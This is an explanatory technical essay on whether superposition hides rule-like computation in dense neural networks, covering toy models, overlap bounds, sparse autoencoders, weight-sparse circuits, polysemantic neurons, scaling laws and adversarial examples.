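# Does superposition hide rule-like computation in dense neural networks, and can sparsity reveal it?

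## What would it mean for a dense network to hide rule-like computation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Training sets those constants through repeated small corrections on examples, so nobody writes down the steps by which the network turns an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out those steps. Much of the field's recent work rests on the idea that a trained network looks disordered partly because it packs a larger, tidier computation into too small a space. On this view, the steps of the larger computation would be simple enough for people to state.

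### Neurons, activations and features

Each neuron in a layer of a neural network multiplies the layer's inputs by its weights (constants set during training), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output for a given input is the neuron's activation. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a dense network nearly all weights are nonzero, so each neuron depends on nearly every neuron in the layer before it.

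Language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which attention layers alternate with layers of ordinary neurons. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Each layer adds its output to a list of numbers called the residual stream, and later layers read the running total. *Mechanistic interpretability part 4* (2025) compares the stream to a shared communication bus. In theory, no coordinate of the stream is special, because one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights and get the same model. In practice, some coordinates do stand out, which Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm.

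A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present with strength fᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … In the best-known example, words are represented as lists of numbers, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a list near the one for "queen". Much of this literature builds on *Toy Models of Superposition*, a report from the AI company Anthropic. In it, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress that only the step from features to activations is linear, and that features can be complicated functions of the input.

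Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and carries two features, "this text is French" and "this text mentions a dog". If French changes only A and dogs change only B, each neuron can be read as one feature. Now rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. French raises A and B by 0.71 each, while a dog lowers A by 0.71 and raises B by 0.71 (ignoring the nonlinear function for the moment). Both neurons are now polysemantic, meaning that each responds to two unrelated features. The layer has lost no information, though, since 0.71A + 0.71B still gives the French feature exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a rotation of this kind to show that polysemantic neurons are not in themselves evidence of superposition.

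Superposition starts with a third feature, such as "this text is computer code", because a plane cannot hold three directions all at right angles to each other. If code takes the direction of B alone, a French text with no code in it gives a false reading of 0.71 for code, which is called interference. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller, and if few features are active at once, the interference seldom adds up to much. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that requires the feature directions to overlap and a single decoder to still be able to read each feature to within a stated tolerance.

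### The hypothesis of a larger sparse network

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data do store features in superposition, and that one of them could also calculate absolute values on shared neurons. They suggested that practical networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network is hypothetical and represents the same features without interference, while the real one does the same work with fewer neurons and some error. They hedged this proposal heavily, writing that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real ones. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restate the hypothesis with less hedging, describing dense models as "an approximation to the computations of a much larger untangled sparse network".

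The hypothesis is hard to test, partly because "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues found no definition that satisfied them, but their working definition was roughly the properties to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. This definition already assumes the larger network, so finding features is not in itself evidence for that network.

Some larger sparse network can always reproduce a dense network's behaviour on a given set of examples, since one could build a lookup table with a separate neuron for each example. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, raise a similar worry about sparse descriptions of activations, which in the limit assign one unit to each data point and become less interpretable. They also leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or only pragmatically useful.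 The existence of a larger sparse network that matches the dense one is therefore little evidence that the dense network hides rules. One would also have to show that the sparse network's steps are rules and that the dense network follows them.

### Four tests for rule-like computation

A forward pass, the calculation that leads from input to output, is deterministic. The same input and weights give the same numbers, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. When a chatbot gives different answers to the same question, the randomness usually enters afterwards, when the software draws a word from the probabilities the model has computed. Interference is also a fixed function of the input. "Semi-deterministic", which is not a standard term, would therefore be a misleading name for rule-like computation hidden by interference. The open question is whether the computation follows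 simple rules that interference obscures.

Four tests help make this question concrete, and Gao and colleagues' experiments are relevant to each. They trained small transformers on Python code while holding most weights at zero, then looked for circuits, the subsets of parts and connections that carry out particular tasks. In their simplest task, the network has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

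A computation is rule-like only if its rule can be stated in far less space than a list of its inputs and outputs. The quotation-mark circuit meets this condition easily. One signal is positive on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The rule must also be the one the network actually uses, which may differ from the one a programmer would write. On a task about closing nested lists, the researchers concluded that the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold, rather than counting brackets as a person might.

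The rule should also need only a few parts on any one input. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels and points at which layers read from or write to the residual stream), joined by 9 nonzero weights. But even a rule as simple as logical AND may not have a small circuit. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a toy network with a restricted number of neurons to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs, and describes the resulting circuits as dense. Whether a circuit is small depends on what counts as a part. The real network spreads the work over many neurons, but the hypothetical larger network could have one unit for each AND, and the strong hypothesis predicts few parts only in the larger network. Sharkey and colleagues similarly warn that single neurons and attention heads, the units that the architecture supplies, are often polysemantic, and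 that some representations may span several layers.

If a computation is rule-like, rounding should restore its exact answer. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 and interference turns it into 0.1 or 0.8. As long as the error always stays below one half, rounding at 0.5 removes it, and the next step starts from the exact value. Gao and colleagues tried this by forcing every node in their circuits to take one of two values. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, though the results were noisy. Rounding generally worked better in larger networks. Setting more of the weights to zero shrinks the circuits but tended to make rounding work less well, so a network can improve on one test while getting worse on another. Some signals had three meaningful levels (outside a list, inside one, inside a nested one), which rounding to three values could preserve. Others grew steadily along the text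 and had no distinct levels to round to. A computation that fails this test may still be intelligible, since a smooth formula can be simple, but it is not rule-like in the sense at issue.

Finally, the rule must hold on new inputs and under ablation, which means removing a part of the network or replacing it with a neutral value. Gao and colleagues froze every node outside a circuit at its average activation and found that the circuit could still do the task. When they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance collapsed. Freezing a node at its average is a lenient test. A stricter one replaces the activation with any value that the node takes on other inputs, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet that standard. They also predicted from the averaging rule for brackets that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the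 model to close a nested list as though it were flat. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. This result is better evidence than the ablations because the researchers had not fitted their explanation to those inputs.

### Storage, calculation and description

The strong hypothesis combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the features a network stores overlap. The second is that its calculations overlap too, so that a layer computes more new features than it has neurons. The third is that a sparse description of the network recovers those calculations.

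A network can store features in overlapping directions without overlapping the calculations it does on them. A layer could receive a hundred features in overlapping directions and transform only fifty of them, with one neuron for each. This is hard to detect from a network's performance. One toy network, whose inputs were carried in overlapping directions, appeared to compute 100 separate ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and its error was lower than that of a baseline that computes 50 and neglects the rest. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), the advantage probably came from noise that mixed different inputs into the training targets. Without that mixing, the network did not beat the baseline, so its calculations probably did not overlap.

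Overlapping calculation also does not imply that a sparse description will recover it. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a later toy network, trained with a different measure of error, that does seem to calculate on shared neurons. The planned next step is to use the worked-out solution as an answer key for interpretability methods, which is useful only because a method might fail to find it. A method might fail because the most popular sparse descriptions are built from activations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that such a description covers what goes into and comes out of the network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. Two sets of weights that produced the same activations on the sampled inputs would receive the same description, even if they computed those activations differently.

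### Three senses of sparsity

The word "sparse" adds to the confusion, because it applies to features, to the units of a description and to weights.

Feature sparsity means that only a few of all possible features are active on any one input. In toy experiments, researchers set the sparsity by making each feature zero with a chosen probability. Nobody has a complete list of features to count in a real model, but rare ones are easy to think of. Elhage and colleagues remark that language models have information about people, including the researchers themselves, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (words or word fragments).

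A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units, called latents. The encoder turns the activations into a wide set of latents, and the decoder turns the latents back into activations. The units are called latents rather than features because they are only candidates for features. Training makes the latents sparse, so their sparsity alone doesn't show that the original network's features are sparse.

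Weight sparsity means that most of a network's weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They set a separate, much looser limit on activations, allowing one in four to be nonzero. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only some of its blocks of neurons, but it is not sparse in this sense because nearly all its weights are nonzero.

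The strong hypothesis shifts between these meanings. Elhage and colleagues model the larger network through its activations, most of which are zero on any given input. Gao and colleagues look for the untangled computation by making the weights sparse. A feature that is active on one input in a million could still depend on thousands of other features, so evidence that features are rare is not yet evidence that a computation has few parts.

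### A ladder of evidence

Claims about features also differ in how much they assert. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, which the table gives in plain words.

| Level | What a researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| Represented | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess that ignores them. |
| Readable | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance. |
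| Identified | A method finds the feature's actual direction, up to order, sign and scale. |
| Substitutable | The network behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces its activations. |
| Causally used | A change to the feature changes behaviour, and does so by the claimed route. |
| Explained | The account predicts the effects of changes, inside the network and in its behaviour, to which nobody fitted it. |

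The survey measures how readable a feature is with the score R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reading) / (variance of the feature). A perfect reading scores 1, and always guessing the feature's average scores 0. A low score from a linear probe does not show that the feature is absent, because a nonlinear decoder can succeed where every linear one fails.

Meeting one level does not always imply meeting those below it, and success at a low level can be very weak evidence that the network uses a feature. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random single-layer networks make the AND of every pair of inputs readable. A researcher who probed such a network would find many "computed features", although training had put none of them there and no later step relied on them. Showing that a trained network calculates on overlapping features therefore requires evidence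 of causal use as well as an accurate readout. The claim that a sparse description recovers those calculations belongs to the highest level. A reconstruction that only preserves the network's output does not establish this claim, since a substitute can produce the same output by a different calculation.

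## How can a network store more features than it has dimensions?

A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions will have some interference between them. Whether the extra features are worth the interference depends on how often the features are active together and how the next layer reads them. Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a network small enough to inspect completely.

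### The toy model

The network receives a list f of d feature values, compresses it into m numbers and tries to rebuild the original list. The compression is linear, h = Wf, where column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. To read feature i, the network multiplies h by the same direction, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies a ReLU:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The data are artificial. Each feature is zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ is larger for features that matter more to a task. The experiment therefore starts from a list of features like the one the strong hypothesis attributes to a larger sparse network. It can show that training compresses such a list into overlapping directions, but not that a language model has such a list.

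A network with two dimensions can store more of five features when those features are sparser. When all the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and ignores the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and leaves out the least important. At 90%, Elhage and colleagues show that the network stores all five features, arranged in a pentagon.

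Without the ReLU, none of this happens. The network stores the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. Its loss has roughly the form

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the increase in the second sum always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. The ReLU changes this because it turns negative readings into zero. If only one feature is active, an overlap that pushes another feature's reading below zero adds no error. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a positive overlap of 0.31, so the ReLU alone does not remove the error between them. A negative bias can remove these small positive errors, but it also lowers the readings of features that are present. As features become rarer, inputs with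 a single active feature make up more of the loss, and sharing dimensions adds less error.

### Phase changes and polygons

Elhage and colleagues tested how abruptly sharing begins by reducing the model to two features and one dimension, then varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The trained model dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in that dimension, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. The researchers also calculated the loss of three candidate solutions: W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1], which stores the features in opposite directions. The candidate with the lowest loss changes where two loss curves cross, and they describe this as a phase change.

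In a comment published alongside the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version of this case with no bias. He found another solution, the "confused feature", in which both features point the same way. It occurs when both are important and often active. He also found that the best weights sometimes move smoothly from one arrangement towards another instead of jumping.

With many equally important features, the arrangements become more elaborate. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives:

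Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for features arranged in tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. These shapes tend to lie in subspaces at right angles to each other, so features in different shapes do not interfere.

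The researchers wrote that this geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and thought it might be partly specific to their model. Later work supports their caution. Shi and colleagues report that a related model by Scherlis and colleagues, which has a quadratic objective, tends to put features in one large overlapping block. They also report that correlated features can form clusters and cycles instead of polygons.

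In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions only if E[f⁴]/E[f²]², a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values, exceeds 3. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a ratio of 1/p, so it meets this condition if it is active on fewer than a third of inputs. The threshold applies to that model's loss and may not hold for other networks.

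Bal (2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*) repeated the original experiment with three random starting points per setting and again found that sparse features shared dimensions. One control had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so no features needed to share a dimension. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still appeared to overlap after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features can therefore look superposed because training stopped too early.

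Bal's figures for where sharing begins are less reliable. They imply that 160 always-active features each get a dedicated dimension in a 20-dimensional layer, which is impossible, probably because Bal's formula for Dᵢ does not scale wᵢ to length one. Bal also describes a new regime of "diffuse sharing", in which each of 160 features gets about 0.08 of a dimension. Scaling wᵢ to length one raises this to about 0.11, close to the 0.125 each feature would get if the 20 dimensions were divided evenly.

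### The smallest case

Shi and colleagues calculate what a network gains and loses when two features share one dimension. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂, and reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
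| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact unless both features are active, in which case the network reads both as absent. Each feature's squared error is then 1, so its mean squared error is p². Its variance is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

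A linear readout of the same number does much worse. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. For rare features, it gives about 1/2 when f₁ is active alone and about −1/2 when f₂ is active alone, so it is wrong by about 1/2 in both cases. Its R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so

R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

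The result does not depend on p. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for features like these, which a nonlinear decoder can read to the required accuracy but no linear decoder can.

Sharing isn't always worthwhile, even with the ReLU. Storing f₁ exactly and always guessing the average of f₂ gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Sharing gives 2p², which is smaller only if p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.09 without it.

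The remaining error also differs from ordinary interference because rounding cannot remove it. In the last row of the table, h has the same value as when neither feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. A high average score can hide this error, but at p = 0.1 the network misses f₁ on one in ten of the inputs where it is present. If the two features always occurred together, h would always be zero and the network would lose both. Accordingly, when Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on correlated features, the models tended to store them in directions at right angles, or close together if there were too few dimensions for that. Features that rarely occurred together were more likely to point in opposite directions.

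Three features in a plane show both kinds of error. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative readings of the other two and the result is exact. If two are active at strength 1, each reads as 1/2 and the third as 0. When features can only be 0 or 1, a threshold of 1/4 corrects that error. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, the same as when no feature is active.

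### How much the directions must overlap

For larger layers, there is a lower limit on the total overlap. If d directions of length one share m dimensions, then

Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

The proof uses the d × d table of all the overlaps, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes) add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal d/m. The squared entries therefore add up to at least d²/m, and subtracting d for the diagonal entries gives the bound.

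For 100 features in 50 dimensions, the bound on the total squared overlap is 100 × 50/50 = 100. Spread over 9,900 ordered pairs, that gives an average squared overlap of at least about 0.01, or a typical overlap of about 0.1. An active feature would then change the reading of another by about a tenth of the active feature's strength. If five other features are active, the errors could add up to 0.5 in the worst case, but with random signs they would typically come to about 0.22. The bound applies only to the geometry, and the harm to performance also depends on which features are active and how the network reads them.

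Shi and colleagues derive a related limit on linear readouts. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear readout achieves an average R² of at most m/d, which is 1/2 here, as in the two-feature case. Making the features rarer does not improve this score.

A linear readout of a very rare feature can still be useful when its R² is poor, because R² compares the error with the feature's variance, which is small for rare features. Suppose a feature is 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, and its reading is wrong by 0.1 on every input. The mean squared error is 0.01 and the variance is only about 0.0001, so R² is about −99. Yet a threshold at 1/2 would detect the feature correctly every time. Thresholding is a nonlinear step, and rule-like computation needs this kind of rounding. For such computation, it is therefore more useful to ask how wide the layer must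 be to keep every error below 1/2.

### What different readouts require

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, answer this question for linear readouts. They assume that at most k of the d features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1, and they require one fixed linear map to read every feature to within an error ε on every such input. They prove that on the order of k² log d dimensions are enough for a fixed ε, and that on the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k) are necessary when d is large enough compared with k.

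The first result follows from choosing directions at random. In a wide layer, random directions are nearly at right angles, and every overlap can be made smaller than ε/k, where ε is the error limit and k is the number of active features. The combined interference from k features is then less than ε, even if it all adds up in the same direction. With an error limit of 1/2 and ten active features, the formula in the proof gives a width of about 23,000 for a million features and about 34,000 for a billion. With twenty active features, the width for a million features rises to about 91,000. These are the widths this simple construction needs, not the smallest possible, but they show that the required width depends far more on the number of active features than on the number stored.

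The lower bound is harder to prove because the readout may use different directions from the ones that store the features. Garg and colleagues show that in a layer that is too narrow, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one feature shifts the other's reading by more than ε/k, so some feature has at least 2k others that each shift its reading by more than ε/k. At least k of those shifts have the same sign, so an input where only k features with same-sign shifts are active produces an error above ε.

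The bound still applies to features that are 0 or 1 if we add a bias and a ReLU to each reading. If ReLU(v · h + b) is positive exactly when a feature is present, then v · h is already larger on every input with the feature than on any input without it. The ReLU in the two-feature example reduced the average error but did not help distinguish any new combination of features.

Requiring every input to succeed is demanding. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) requires success only with high probability and finds that a width proportional to k is then enough. Interference with random signs partly cancels, so it usually grows more slowly than in the worst case. However, the paper notes that compositional reasoning may depend on unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July". A rule has to work for these too, but a guarantee about most inputs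 may not cover them.

A more powerful decoder needs less width even in the worst case. Compressed sensing methods recover sparse signals from few measurements, in this case by finding the sparsest feature values that produce h. In the three-feature example, suppose the first two features are active at strength 1. The ReLU readout gives 1/2 for each. The nonnegative values that produce the same h are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for any t ≥ 0. Choosing the values with the smallest total gives t = 0, which recovers the correct strengths, (1, 1, 0).

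If W approximately preserves the lengths of sparse inputs, as suitable random matrices do, and the decoder knows W, this kind of search recovers every input with at most k active features from about k log(d/k) dimensions. Doubling k then roughly doubles the required width instead of quadrupling it. But the decoder must solve an optimisation problem for each input, whereas the next layer of a network has only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity. Compressed sensing therefore shows how much information a layer could hold, while the linear bound is closer to what the next layer can use in one step.

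Both results allow the number of features to grow exponentially with width only if k stays fixed. In the toy model, each feature is active with a fixed probability, so adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the number of recoverable features can grow only in proportion to width in this case, with a multiplier that rises as the features get sparser.

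### Why good reconstruction does not identify the directions

All these results assume that the feature directions are known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) points out that this is unrealistic for neural networks, where researchers can observe the activations h but not W or f. They have to infer both, and many pairs of W and f can produce the same activations.

In the earlier example with one neuron for French texts and one for dogs, rotating the two directions by 45 degrees gives a second description that reconstructs every activation just as accurately. Reconstruction error is therefore no basis for choosing between them, but sparsity favors the original directions, because a French text with no dog activates one unit under the original description and two under the rotated one.

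That preference for sparsity can also select the wrong description. If we add a third unit for "a French text that mentions a dog", pointing along the sum of the two original directions, reconstruction is still perfect, and a text with both properties needs one active unit instead of two. The three-unit description is therefore sparser, even though the layer was built from two features. Trained dictionaries can fail in similar ways.

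The phrase "the direction of a feature" can be ambiguous, because a feature is stored along one direction and read along another. Accurate reading only requires a feature's reading direction to be nearly at right angles to the storage directions of other features. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one large vector to every storage direction and a different one to every reading direction. All the storage directions then become nearly parallel, and each feature's storage and reading directions are nearly at right angles, but the readout still works. If both sets of directions must have lengths close to one, accurate reading requires each feature's two directions to nearly coincide.

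Identifying the directions therefore takes further assumptions or better access to the network. Shi and colleagues describe Liu's proof that one can recover overlapping directions in certain functions by choosing inputs and observing noisy outputs, provided the directions and responses meet some technical conditions. Dictionary methods, however, usually have only a sample of activations. In the cases that Cui and colleagues analysed, even the optimal sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse, which nobody can check directly in a trained network.

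## Do trained language models store features in overlapping directions?

Toy models of superposition start from a known list of features, but nobody has such a list for a trained language model. Sparse autoencoders can produce one, but their latents are only candidate features. Researchers have therefore also looked for overlap among features they can name in advance, such as particular phrases, the tokens in a model's vocabulary, or the classes of an image classifier.

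### Compound words on shared neurons

Some of the early evidence comes from probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probing, which restricts each classifier to a few neurons, to test more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. The models range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers believed they had found the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

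The researchers studied 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different together than apart. A model receives the two words as separate tokens and has to combine them. For each compound, the researchers looked for neurons that fire on the pair but not when either word appears with a different word. Many neurons seemed to meet this test almost perfectly. But on a much wider body of text, these neurons also responded to many different unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

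Several such neurons together can identify a phrase that one alone cannot. Three neurons in the same layer all fire on "social security" but differ in the other phrases they respond to, so the sum of their activations is largest when all three fire. In the text the researchers examined, this sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens. Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at a given position, so no two are ever active at once. This removes the main source of interference, even though a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs.

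The weights gave some further support. In an idealised version of this arrangement, a neuron needs large input weights and a large negative bias so that partial matches don't activate it. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mostly in early layers and suggest that the first quarter of the neuron layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

Other features seem to have neurons of their own. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and had little effect on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one, and the effect may be smaller because more of them carry similar information. Both neurons appeared to be dedicated to French, so neither figure is evidence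 of overlap. But it is hard to prove that a neuron is dedicated to one feature. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and a rare second feature could be missing from any random sample of text.

These experiments do not count more features than dimensions. Twenty-one compounds are far fewer than the neurons in a layer, and the idea that the same layer handles thousands of others is inferred from the number of common phrases, not measured. A probe can also succeed because of composition, where a model represents a feature by combining simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A one-neuron classifier would do badly and a three-neuron classifier would do well, just as for "social security", even though each neuron has a single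 clear meaning. Composition is a less likely explanation for the compound words, whose neurons respond to unrelated phrases, but those neurons could be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition.

### Other explanations of polysemantic neurons

Neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap, because the features' directions may be rotated away from the neurons, as in the earlier example of French texts and dogs. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors lining features up with neurons. This effect is weaker for features that rarely occur together, because mixing them seldom causes errors. The "social security" result is evidence against a random rotation, which would spread each feature so thinly over the layer that three neurons would not be enough to detect it well. The result does not rule out milder mixing within small groups of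 neurons.

Features can also share a neuron by chance. Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, mention regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights or activations small) as one cause. Suppose each of 100 features is assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs would share one while roughly 900 neurons stayed unused. Chance could easily explain a neuron that represents two features, but it is a poorer explanation for one that represents a great many, unless the total number of features is very large.

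Noise during training has a similar effect. Dropout, which switches off random neurons, leads a network to spread each feature over several neurons so that the feature survives when some are off. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the estimated number of features in small networks by up to half, perhaps because the extra copies take up space. Neurons can therefore become more polysemantic while the layer stores fewer features.

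Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron responds to several concepts, the inputs that activate it may share a word form. A neuron that fires on both river banks and savings banks could be detecting the word "bank". Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see a single concept in a neuron that doesn't represent one. Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, found that the inputs that most activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activate a trained neuron. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much rotation, noise and superposition each contribute to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

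### The output layer and the effect of width

The final layer of a language model, called the language-model head, has more directions than dimensions. It has one direction for each token in the vocabulary and scores a token by multiplying the activations by that token's direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of Llama 3 8B, which has more than 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. If all the directions have length one, the lower limit on total overlap implies an average squared overlap of at least 0.00024, or a typical overlap of about 0.015.

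Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether such overlaps explain why wider models make better predictions. They trained a version of the toy model in which some features are more common than others, and used weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, to control how many features the model stored. Under weak superposition, a model with m dimensions stores roughly the m most common features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, summing the frequencies beyond the m-th gives a loss proportional to 1/m^(α−1).

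Under strong superposition, the model stores all the features and its loss comes from interference. The squared error in reading a feature is roughly the squared overlap between features, which is about 1/m when features far outnumber the m dimensions. The loss should therefore fall in proportion to 1/m, regardless of the exact feature frequencies. The loss in the toy models followed this pattern for α up to about 1.5 and fell faster for higher α.

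To test the prediction on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and collected the losses of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

loss = C/mᵃ + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so under weak superposition α − 1 would be close to zero and extra width would hardly help. The measured exponents are much nearer to the prediction for strong superposition, though 0.91 is still below 1 by more than twice the stated uncertainty.

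This argument assumes that tokens are the features. A property such as "this text is French" has no direction of its own in the head, and Liu and colleagues did not measure overlaps in the hidden layers. Within the head, the average squared overlap roughly followed 1/m, which is exactly the expected squared overlap of two random unit vectors. The measurement therefore shows that the token directions are well spread out, but not that training arranged them to reduce interference.

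An exponent near 1 could also arise if many parameters did the same job with independent noise, because averaging them would make the error proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues discuss this explanation but think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires. Wider language models are also usually deeper. Liu and colleagues expect the loss from limited depth to fall at a similar rate, but they do not know its formula, so their fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Models that differ only in width would be a cleaner test.

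### Adversarial examples

Interference may also help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Ordinary inputs activate few features, so the interference is usually small. An attacker can change many features slightly in ways that make the interference add up.

Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 50 dimensions, with overlaps of 0.1, and an attacker can move every feature up or down by 0.05. The attacker can shift the reading of one feature by 0.05 directly and by 99 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.495 through interference from the others. The total shift of 0.545 is enough to change the result when readings are rounded at 0.5. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis propose that this kind of interference may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues had already found that,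 as superposition formed in their toy models, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Stevinson and colleagues calculated which input changes should do the most damage in an artificial task. A matrix E compresses the evidence for several classes into a narrow layer, and the network scores each class i along its own direction wᵢ. A change δ to the input raises the score of class a relative to class b by (wₐ − w_b) · Eδ. For a change of fixed size, this is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(wₐ − w_b). If the directions for other classes overlap with wₐ or w_b, the most damaging change also alters the evidence for those classes, even though that evidence is irrelevant to the choice between a and b.

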